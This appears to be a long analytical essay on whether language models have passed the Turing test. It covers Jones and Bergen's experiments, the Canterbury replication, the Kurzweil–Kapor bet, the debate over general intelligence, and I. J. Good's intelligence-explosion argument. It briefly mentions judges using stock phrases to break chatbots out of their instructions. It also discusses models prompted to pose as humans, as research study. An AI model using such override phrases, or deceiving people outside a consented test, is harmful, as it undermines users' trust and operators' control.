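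On BBC radio in 1952, Turing said that a machine would pass only if it fooled "a considerable portion" of a jury of people who were not experts on machines. That could well be less than half, which supports Warwick and Shah. But he also said, as Temtsin and colleagues report, that it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed his test. Two years earlier he had expected machines to reach the 30% figure in about fifty years. Either he had doubled his estimate or, more plausibly, he never thought of 30% as a pass. The 30% figure is therefore better read as a forecast, and on that reading Goostman failed.

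In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing imagines an experiment with a number of interrogators and statistics on how often they identify the players correctly. The blog post *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* therefore goes too far when it rejects any percentage as a pass mark on the ground that Turing called a statistical survey absurd. He was calling it absurd to settle the meaning of "machine" and "think" by polling people on how they use the words. The post makes a stronger point when it says that a real pass would take a lifelong capacity for conversation, like a pen-pal's, though that is a much more demanding test than any Turing described.

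### The Loebner Prize and the first language models

The Loebner Prize, the yearly chatbot contest that Hayes and Ford complained about, had set a stricter pass mark since 1991. Each year the best program won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. The first program to fool half the judges in a three-party text game would win a silver medal and $25,000, and one that passed a version of Harnad's Total Turing Test, which requires a robot body, would win a gold medal and $100,000. The organisers tried games of 5 to 25 minutes. The contest stopped after 2019 without anyone having won the silver or the gold.

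Language models began to do better soon afterwards, at first in easier games. In "Human or Not?", an online game that about 1.5 million people played, each player chatted with one partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person. Players facing a chatbot identified it 60% of the time, not much better than chance. In a later two-party experiment, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and its successor GPT-4o 77% of the time.

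Two-party scores are hard to interpret, because a judge who trusts everyone will call every machine human. The three-party game removes this problem because the judge knows that exactly one partner is a machine. In three-party games with older language models, judges caught the machine more than 90% of the time. Temtsin and colleagues describe a three-party experiment with ChatGPT-4 in which judges were right in nine games, but there were only ten games in total. Its author did not explain why each game lasted seven minutes.

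### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The best evidence that machines have passed comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which reports two sets of five-minute games and a later set of fifteen-minute games. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego, registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which made it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

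For the five-minute games, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at their university and then 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers pay volunteers to take part in studies. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden human. The judge saw a split screen with a person on one side and a machine on the other, sent the first message to each, and could write only one message at a time. No message could exceed 300 characters. After five minutes at most, the judge said which partner was human, how confident they were and why. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 of these games. A typical game lasted a little over four minutes and contained eight messages.

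The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, and a modern copy of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. The software delayed each machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that their speed would not reveal it as a machine. Every language model received a basic prompt, which said that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. The prompt also included facts a human player would know, such as how the game screen worked, recent news, and what the Prolific volunteers were earning or which psychology courses were running that term. In some games GPT-4.5 and Llama also received a persona prompt, which instructed them to be a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

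Jones and Bergen measured each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50%. The results below include the later fifteen-minute games.

| Machine | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
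| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

GPT-4.5 with the persona passed comfortably. Judges mistook it for the human in 185 of 254 games, and its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups. Llama's pass is less secure. It scored clearly above 50% with the Prolific participants but won only 49 of 108 games with the students, which is consistent with a true rate of about 36% to 55%. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because the score is not significantly below 50%. A larger experiment might have shown that students could spot Llama slightly more often than not.

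Judges who pay no attention will also produce a 50% win rate, a version of Hayes and Ford's complaint, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check. If judges could not tell a program of a couple of hundred lines from a person, their failure to identify GPT-4.5 would not show that it converses like one. Judges usually identified ELIZA, but it still won nearly a quarter of its games, more than one might hope. Some judges chose it because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, so not all its wins came from carelessness.

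Careless judging can't explain the main result. Random guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%, so it can make a poor machine look nearly human, but it can't lift a machine above 50%. Suppose every win for ELIZA came from a judge guessing at random. Guessers are wrong half the time, so about 46% of all verdicts, twice ELIZA's win rate, would have been guesses. For GPT-4.5 to reach 73% overall, the attentive judges would have had to choose it more than nine times out of ten.

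Jones and Bergen discuss a different worry about the 73% rate. If judges pick the machine that often, it is not strictly indistinguishable from a person. A judge who knew this and always reversed their first impression would have identified GPT-4.5 in nearly three games out of four. Jones and Bergen reply that two real people would not split the votes evenly either, because one of them usually seems more human. That seems a fair answer for a test in which the machine's aim is to persuade the judge, but it means a high score partly reflects what people expect humans and machines to sound like.

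The students identified the human more accurately than the Prolific volunteers did, whichever machine they faced. They may have benefited from knowing the same campus as the hidden human, including its lunch spots and current slang. Even so, they chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student more than two times in three. Jones and Bergen also asked about age, knowledge of language models and how often people used chatbots, but none of these predicted accuracy in both groups.

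### How much of the result is the persona?

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, without any change to the model. With only the basic prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen chose the persona after it did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. This was reasonable, since they then tested it on new games, but the main results therefore show what these models can do under favourable instructions, not what a model does when someone simply tells it to seem human.

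Temtsin and colleagues see a resemblance to Goostman. In the earlier two-party experiment with GPT-4, the researchers told the model to be young, "kind of sassy", ignorant of most things and bad at maths. A judge makes allowances for such a character, as Goostman's judges did for a foreign child. The persona in the three-party games is less extreme, because Jones and Bergen describe it as knowledgeable about internet culture, but it still gives the model an excuse for short answers and sloppy spelling.

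Jones and Bergen defend giving a model a persona prompt by arguing that every machine runs on instructions somebody wrote, including ELIZA with its two hundred lines. A language model with no instructions would fail trivially, by telling the judge it was an AI. Engineers could also train the persona into the model instead of prompting it, and nobody would then think the pass any less real. Jones and Bergen add that in a three-party game a machine has to seem more human than an actual person, and it can't do that just by avoiding obvious mistakes.

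This defence works for the question of whether machines have passed, because the man in Turing's imitation game was also playing a part and Turing expected the machine to pretend. But the human players may have been at a small disadvantage, because nobody told them what kind of person judges find convincing. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. They also concede that, as the gap between the two prompts shows, the models could not work out for themselves how to appear human. That limitation matters more for claims about general intelligence than for the pass itself.

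### Does a longer game help the judge?

Critics of the five-minute game suspected that the judges ran out of time. The data gave this a little support, since judges facing Llama were right more often in longer games, though the same pattern did not appear in the games overall. So Jones and Bergen ran 396 new games with 205 Prolific volunteers, in which nobody could stop before fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

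Judges exchanged a median of 22 messages with each partner, nearly three times as many as before, and still failed to identify the language models. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), only just significantly above chance, and Llama won 84 of 151 (56%). Judges usually identified ELIZA, which won 16 of 95 games (17%).

Temtsin and colleagues point out that the margins had shrunk and ask whether still longer games, or games with no time limit, would change the outcome. It's hard to tell how much the extra time contributed. GPT-5 is a different model from GPT-4.5, so its lower score could have nothing to do with game length. Llama is the fairer comparison, because both tests used the same model, the same kind of prompt and volunteers from the same website. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Both changes go in the direction the critics expected, but with this many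 games either could be chance. If longer games do help judges, fifteen minutes was not enough to bring Llama's win rate below 50%.

### A test with no time limit

Temtsin and colleagues also argue that nobody had followed Turing's instructions, because Turing never set 50% as the pass mark. His benchmark was the original party game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, so an experimenter has to run both that game and the version with a machine. Temtsin and colleagues did so in person at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with 37 usable games of each kind and 185 participants, each of whom took part only once.

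Temtsin and colleagues controlled the conditions carefully. The judge sat alone in a room with two laptops, each connected to a hidden contestant, and had no time limit. After a practice session, the judge played the game and then labelled one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". Because Turing had said the jury should not be experts, the researchers excluded computer scientists and philosophers from the computer game and psychologists from the man-woman game. They also kept participants from meeting beforehand.

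The computer, which was running OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, fooled the judge in one of 37 games, while men pretending to be women fooled the judge in 21 of 37. By Turing's own question, the computer clearly failed, whatever pass mark is chosen.

The computer games lasted about 14 minutes on average and the man-woman games about 24. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other experimenters found that machines passed. They also think their result may hold for other language models, since progress in the field has been incremental.

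Neither suggestion follows from the data. The average game with a computer at Canterbury was about as long as Jones and Bergen's longer games, yet judges were right 97% of the time against GPT-4-Turbo and 41% against GPT-5. Something other than time must account for most of that gap. Temtsin and colleagues also found that a game's length did not predict whether the judge was right, but judges gave only one wrong verdict in the games with a computer, so the study had little chance of detecting such an effect.

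The model and the prompt are more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo is older than any of the models that passed, and Temtsin and colleagues chose it over GPT-4 because it was cheaper. Their prompt told it to be a student at the university, to answer in formal language in no more than two sentences, and to make frequent grammatical mistakes, which is an odd way for a student to chat. The prompt also told the model to pause before replying, but a language model only produces text and can't do this by itself. If nothing else in the software slowed the replies, a judge could have spotted the machine by its speed. Jones and Bergen had found that changing only the prompt moved a model's win rate by 37 points.

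However, the Canterbury experiment exposes a weakness in the online games. Its judges caught GPT-4-Turbo 97% of the time, while Jones and Bergen's judges caught ELIZA, a far cruder program, only 77% of the time in the short games and 83% in the long ones. GPT-4-Turbo is unlikely to be easier to detect than ELIZA. The Canterbury judges were probably more careful, because they came to a laboratory for one game, practised first and sat alone with the task, while the online judges played eight rounds for money or course credit. Temtsin and colleagues also complain that online experimenters can't see what is going on around the players. GPT-4.5 might therefore have scored well below 73% at Canterbury, but only a new experiment could show whether it would have scored below 50%.

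They also worry that a machine in a timed test could write long replies, leaving the judge less time for questions. That can't have mattered much in games with a 300-character limit on each message.

The man-woman game unexpectedly gives Jones and Bergen some support. If men were bad at passing as women, a 50% win rate would be the wrong standard for a machine. But the Canterbury men won 57% of their games, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. Chance is therefore a fair substitute for the benchmark Turing described, at least in the one experiment that has measured both. Llama's 56% and GPT-5's 59% are close to the men's rate, and GPT-4.5's 73% is well above it, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different judges and conditions. Temtsin and colleagues recommend that anyone who repeats the test still run both games. Doing so with a current model and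 a persona prompt would be by far the best way to resolve the disagreement.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor requires much more than any of these experiments. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out their agreed rules. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or nominate someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third with a middle position. The committee picks three human judges and three humans to compete against the computer. The judges must not know these competitors personally or by reputation.

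Each judge then interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours apiece, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. Both the humans and the computer try to seem as human as possible, and all of them may invent a life story. At the end, the computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three humans.

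The second condition is harder to meet than the first, even for a machine that the judges can't tell from the humans at all. If each judge knew that one of the four was a machine and guessed which, a judge would be wrong three times in four, and at least two of the three judges would be wrong about 84% of the time, so the machine would meet the first condition fairly easily. To meet the second, it has to finish in the top two of the four, with ties counting in its favour. Ignoring ties, it would do that only half the time, so it could lose a trial by bad luck. A session consists of at least three trials, and the general rules let the committee decide how many the computer must win.

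The other major difference is time. In Jones and Bergen's longer games, a judge exchanged a median of 22 messages with each partner. At that pace, a two-hour interview would have about 175. A character who knows little and answers briefly may be plausible for fifteen minutes, but a judge with two hours can return to an earlier answer, ask for details of an invented childhood, or teach the candidate something and check whether it has learnt it. The Canterbury judges could continue for as long as they wanted, but stopped after 14 minutes on average. Judges in the bet can't stop early, and a committee that includes Kapor's representative is unlikely to choose judges who are easy to fool.

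The rule that judges and human rivals must not have their intelligence enhanced by machines is now outdated. Its definition of enhancement mentions the use of an external computer. Kurzweil and Kapor presumably wanted to exclude people with brain implants and people taking advice from an AI during the test, but read literally, the rule would be hard to apply to anyone who grew up with a search engine. This need not stop the test, because Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change a rule that proves unfair or unworkable, and the committee can do so if either man is unavailable.

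The bet runs until the end of 2029 and is administered by the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit organisation that promotes long-term thinking. Kurzweil or a committee member can call an earlier session if they pay for it. Otherwise the final session takes place in 2029. About five years before the deadline, Kurzweil told Science Friday that he saw no reason to change his date, although he thought a pass would probably come earlier.

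Forecasters mostly expect Ray Kurzweil to win his Turing Test bet, but they disagree about how likely that is. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to users of the forecasting website Metaculus. In October 2025, 525 of them gave a combined probability of 85%. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were more doubtful. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. In November, two similar questions listed alongside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* stood at 52% and 55%.

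Part of the gap may come from the wording. Manifold's question about Kurzweil's bet resolves to yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won. A trader who is sure that some machine will be good enough by 2029 could still hesitate to bet on yes, because the committee might quarrel or the test might never be held.

Another forecast suggests that 85% was too high even without those complications. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) covers a similarly demanding test but isn't tied to the bet. In October 2025 the median answer from 175 forecasters was 10 May 2029, about two months later than in an earlier version of the forecast. The forecast included a 25% chance that no AI would pass until after October 2033. A median of May 2029 implies only a little over a 50% chance of a pass by the end of that year, which is close to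 Manifold's prices and far below 85%. All these figures are more than a year old, though, and predate today's leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

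## Are the machines that passed generally intelligent?

Most of the conversations in which machines passed were casual. Jones and Bergen classified what the judges did in their five-minute games, and a game could fall into several classes. In 61% of games the judge made small talk, such as asking about the other player's job or day. In half of the games the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included a test of knowledge or reasoning, a class that includes questions about the news. Turing had imagined an interrogator who asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, but few of the real judges behaved like that.

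The judges' reasons had little to do with intellect either. The largest group, 27%, concerned style, such as a typo, and 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as a player who kept avoiding questions. Judges were right most often when they typed nonsense or tried a stock phrase for breaking a chatbot out of its instructions. Few judges did this, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the tactics worked or whether sharper judges happened to choose them. Questions about the weather or human experiences tended to help least, perhaps because language models learn from a great deal of text about experiences like being in love.

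Judges were unusually accurate when they decided a player was human because it didn't know something "that any AI should know". To win, a language model therefore has to hide much of its knowledge, which would make little sense in the oral examination that Turing compared the game to. The students asked more logic and maths questions than the Prolific volunteers did, and they also caught more machines. But they did better with nearly every kind of question, so the maths questions may not explain their success.

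Jones and Bergen interpret the test as measuring humanlikeness, not intelligence directly. In 1950, a lack of intelligence seemed most likely to give a machine away. Computers have since become so good at arithmetic and chess that skill at them no longer marks a player as human, and judges look for personality instead. Judges also compare the players with their own ideas of what people and chatbots are like. A machine can therefore beat a real person by better matching a judge's idea of a human, and its score could change as the public gets used to chatbots, even if the machine stays the same.

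The win rates confirm that the test does not rank machines by ability. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA when given only the basic prompt, though GPT-4o can write working programs and ELIZA can only match keywords to stock replies. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without giving it any new ability.

GPT-4.5's higher win rate does not justify ranking it above GPT-5, because the two played games of different lengths and only GPT-4.5 faced students. Llama is the only language model that both can be compared against. Among the volunteers, GPT-4.5 was 11 points ahead of Llama in the short games and GPT-5 was 4 points ahead in the long ones. With so few games, chance could easily produce the difference between those leads.

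### The case that general intelligence has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made the best-known argument that machines already have general intelligence in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in Nature. They consider the evidence clear and use the Turing test as only one piece of it. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin works on machine learning theory, and Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the experiment with Jones) is a linguist and computer scientist.

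They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then replace "almost all" with two requirements, breadth across several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong rather than superficial performance in those domains. They judge how much of each is enough by comparison with clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it despite being superhuman at sums. Any exact threshold between the two would be arbitrary, they say, but people can recognise clear cases without one.

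On this account, a machine can be generally intelligent without meeting several popular requirements. Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, quotes Chen as saying that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence. No human is free of error or good at everything, so it would be unfair to demand either of a machine. A machine also does not have to work the way a brain does.

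Chen and colleagues then set out three levels of evidence, each more demanding than the last:

1. The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The expert level covers gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. The superhuman level covers revolutionary scientific discoveries.

In February 2026 they argued that leading language models had reached the first two levels, and that the third wasn't necessary because hardly any human reaches it. People infer one another's understanding from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without inspecting each other's brains, and they argue that evidence for a machine's understanding should accumulate in the same way.

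This argument depends mostly on the expert level. The philosopher Edward Feser complains that it is just a stale appeal to the Turing test, but that isn't quite fair, because an olympiad problem has a correct solution whether or not the examiner thinks a human wrote it, and a machine can't win a medal by seeming introverted and using slang.

### Does the definition hold?

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, criticizes the definition before turning to the evidence. He says it is circular if "cognitive" tasks just means tasks that require intelligence. He also says it is too broad because a perfect imitation would satisfy it, much as defining gold as a yellow metal would include pyrite. Finally, he thinks it lists the products of intelligence but omits its essence, which for him is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason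 from one proposition to another.

The circularity is a small problem in practice, because anyone can list the tasks and check whether a machine does them. The importance of the complaint about imitation depends on what we want to know. Feser can reasonably say that a list of accomplishments doesn't settle whether a machine understands anything, but the list is what matters for judging whether the machine could do the work of an AI researcher.

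Daniel Story raises a more awkward objection in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Critics had said that a language model can't be generally intelligent without a body. Chen and colleagues reply that this is bias towards humans, because people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and because Stephen Hawking was still intelligent when he could interact with the world only through text and synthesised speech. Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, and that humans use their brains to control their bodies. An alien on the radio might be intelligent and still fall short of doing almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Their reply therefore works only if they drop some tasks from the definition.

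Will Conner, another commenter there, adds that many people who think bodies matter believe general intelligence requires getting feedback from an environment and adapting to it, as Hawking did all his life. They don't think flesh itself is special. But a model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message is also getting a kind of feedback. Because that feedback comes from a computer, it would help with software research much more than with repairing a pump.

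Chen and colleagues handle several other objections by comparing machines with people:

- Language models "hallucinate", meaning that they state falsehoods confidently. The reply is that people have false memories and biases and also state them confidently.
- Language models need vastly more examples than a child does. The reply is that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.
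- Language models lack an inner model of the world. The reply is that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.
- Language models do not set their own goals. The reply is that the Oracle of Delphi, if it answered every question accurately but only when asked, would still count as intelligent.

The chess reply is the weakest. Of two masters who play chess equally well, the one who learnt faster would probably do better at an unfamiliar game. General intelligence is supposed to include competence at unfamiliar tasks, so slow learning counts against it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts a similar argument by the AI researcher François Chollet, that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure skill, and that developers can instil skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason.

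The standard for general intelligence may have slipped. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that researchers coined "artificial general intelligence" for systems that are flexible and robust and can transfer what they know to new situations. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Passing a set of tests is a weaker standard. The three also say that current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set up the work and correct it.

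In the blog post *Turing cycles*, a philosopher describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the machines that passed are generally intelligent in one sense but not in another. That answer is sensible for most purposes, but evaluating the singularity argument requires knowing which of those abilities self-improvement needs.

### Two black boxes or one?

Other critics accept that the machines perform well but deny that performance shows intelligence. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat a person and a language model as black boxes and judge both by their output. He argues that when a person solves a problem, intelligence is the only explanation available, because scientists do not yet fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour. Engineers built the language model, however, and know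 that it works by statistically optimising its predictions of the next piece of text. In his view, that mechanism already explains the output, so there is no need to add intelligence. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, an Italian essay on the letter, he adds that a system can be too complex to trace step by step without being mysterious in principle.

He has a point that people know more about how a language model came to exist than about how a mind did. But "it predicts the next piece of text" describes what engineers trained the model to do, not how the trained model finds a proof. Similarly, knowing that evolution favours reproduction doesn't tell anyone how a person solves an equation. Leon Bergen, speaking for the builders, concedes to Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

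Vannacci's standard of proof is also too strict. To establish artificial general intelligence, he wants evidence that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain. No physical system could provide that. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, humans would fail his test too.

Critics have often said that language models only interpolate, meaning that they fill in gaps between examples they have already seen. Philosophers debated this when Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) invited comments on the Nature article. One contributor agreed but thought this mattered less than people suppose, because most human work, including most science, is also interpolation. Another replied that the charge is hard even to state for a system with so many dimensions, because nearly every new input lies outside the range of the examples. This contributor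 also cited studies that trace circuits inside language models and find them carrying out recognisable algorithms.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, makes a better case for looking past the output. Shoppers can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree, he says, but a glance would no longer be enough if they knew that many people were making imitation fruit. In the same way, good conversation is strong evidence of intelligence in a human but weaker evidence in a machine that a large team designed to converse. This reasoning is sound, and it applies especially to the Turing test. It applies less well to tasks whose results people can check directly, just as a shopper who bites into the fruit doesn't need to know where it came from. Maudlin would disagree. When a reader asked whether a machine's output alone could ever be good enough to show intelligence, he said no and cited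 the giant lookup table.

Feser's version compares AI to stage magic. Penn and Teller may invent ever more convincing illusions, but everyone knows the result is not real magic, because they use only sleight of hand. He argues that language models likewise process the shapes of words and not their meanings, so better training improves the simulation but never produces understanding. One of his readers asked whether there is anything a computer will never be able to do because it lacks intelligence in Feser's sense. If there is nothing, his argument, like Searle's, sets no limit on self-improvement. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the Nature article's claim to functionalism, a theory of mind that ties intelligence to what a system does, a link that Feser denies.

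### Great proofs and bad guesses

Chen and colleagues wrote nine months before the most impressive evidence appeared. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, and it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reprints a letter in which Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right starting point and that Claude far outpaced him near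 the finish.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakens one of the standard arguments against trusting test scores. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell explains that a benchmark may overstate a model's ability because the questions, or very similar ones, were in its training data. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. The solution to an unsolved problem can't be in the training data. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had already responded to this point, saying that some of the open problems AI had solved by then were obscure and that the models had quickly searched and recombined existing techniques. The Riemann hypothesis is not obscure, but recombination might partly explain its proof. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof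 of a weaker version, though his first impression of the full proof was very different.

The third of Chen and colleagues' levels, which they thought unnecessary, now looks within reach in mathematics, but the same models may not be as good at everything else. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that the kind of intelligence behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields like maths and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and struggle to plan a wedding.

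Factual questions provide a measure of this unevenness. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, published by the AI-testing firm Artificial Analysis, the firm's AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 open questions and produces two results. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. The "hallucination rate" is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. A model that answers two-thirds of the questions correctly and half of the rest wrongly has a hallucination rate of 50%, although it gives a wrong answer to only one question in six.

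In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but other models had the three lowest hallucination rates, 1%, 12% and 13%. The 1% came from a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B, presumably because it declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly. The hallucination rate therefore measures whether a model declines questions beyond its knowledge, which even a very weak model can do well.

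This partly supports Chen and colleagues, since the most accurate model guessed more readily than a tiny one. But their comparison with human false memories overlooks people's sense of what they don't know. A commenter on Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, and that her mistakes would probably cluster there. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. They often agreed on the rating, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people held back and the models gave confident verdicts. This overconfidence matters less in mathematics, where Lean rejects a bad step, than in work where no automatic check catches mistakes.

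Mitchell calls this pattern jagged intelligence. She writes that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in humans, but not in AI. She describes a study by Apple researchers in which several models did much worse on school arithmetic when a problem included an irrelevant detail, such as that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well not have this weakness. Mitchell's point still undermines Dennett's inference that a machine able to win the imitation game would be clever in every other way, because a small sample of abilities is good evidence of the rest only if abilities tend to occur together.

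In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, expect AI to combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make. They conclude that a silly mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that an excellent result on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not show that it has broad ability. They also doubt that general intelligence is a single quantity. They describe it as an ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and argue that any way of weighting those goals into one score would be arbitrary.

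### What step 2 is worth to the chain

By Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence, it is now reasonable to claim that leading models have it, at least for work that people can do through a keyboard. The evidence is the models' results on olympiad and professional problems, and the working software and new proofs they have produced. The Turing test adds very little to this evidence, because knowing that a machine has passed tells us almost nothing about which of these problems it can solve.

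A looser definition of general intelligence gives less support to later claims about a fast takeoff. Chen and colleagues count an oracle that answers only when asked as generally intelligent, but it would improve itself only if someone asked it to and acted on the answer. Ordinary humans, their other clear case, have existed for a very long time without setting off a runaway increase in intelligence.

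The later claims may not require generality either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss the philosopher Susan Schneider's argument that AI need not match humans task by task on its way to superintelligence. If AI's abilities are this uneven, there may be no particular day when it reaches the human level, and so no clear starting point for a takeoff. A system could be far better than people at the parts of AI research that matter and still be very bad at ordinary social situations. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann proof supports this possibility. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he says the methods behind the proof should carry over to anything "you can definitely test", including making better AI. Understanding AI agrees that the mathematics in the proof resembles the mathematics of making models more capable, but adds that nobody knows whether faster progress will follow.

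## How would human-level AI lead to runaway self-improvement?

The standard form of the argument that machines would improve themselves comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking.

### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The rest takes four steps, and the last two are clearer in Chalmers's retelling than in the original:

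1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than any human can.
3. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it can design something better than humans can, and so something better than itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to every machine after that.

In 1965, Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought someone would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry but declined to guess how later machines would work, since other machines would design them.

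Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from a machine that outperforms everyone at everything. A machine that passes the Turing test has matched ordinary people at conversation, which is a far lower standard. Anyone who claims that passing the test would lead to such an explosion has to explain how the machine would get from that level to the one Good assumes.

Good required more of the machine than his argument needed, because only skill at designing machines matters in the first step. In a 1959 version, quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), he wrote only of a machine "good enough" for people to put to work on designing a better one. He also required too little in one respect, because he compared the machine with individual people, while large companies design modern AI systems, building on the published work of thousands of researchers. A machine slightly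 better than the best single researcher would be very useful, but it couldn't replace all the others by itself.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers restated the argument in 2010 so that opponents could see which part they had to deny. He distinguishes three levels of AI. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that human-level AI will exist before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that.

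Chalmers's first level is close to what a conversational test is supposed to detect, so his second premise covers the step that Good's argument skips. His defense of it relies on human engineers, not on average machines redesigning themselves. He says the engineers will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and someone who has trained an AI by machine learning can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Other ways of making intelligence can't be extended like this. People make human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at that would not give them cleverer children. Likewise, simulating a brain more accurately on a computer would not make it more intelligent.

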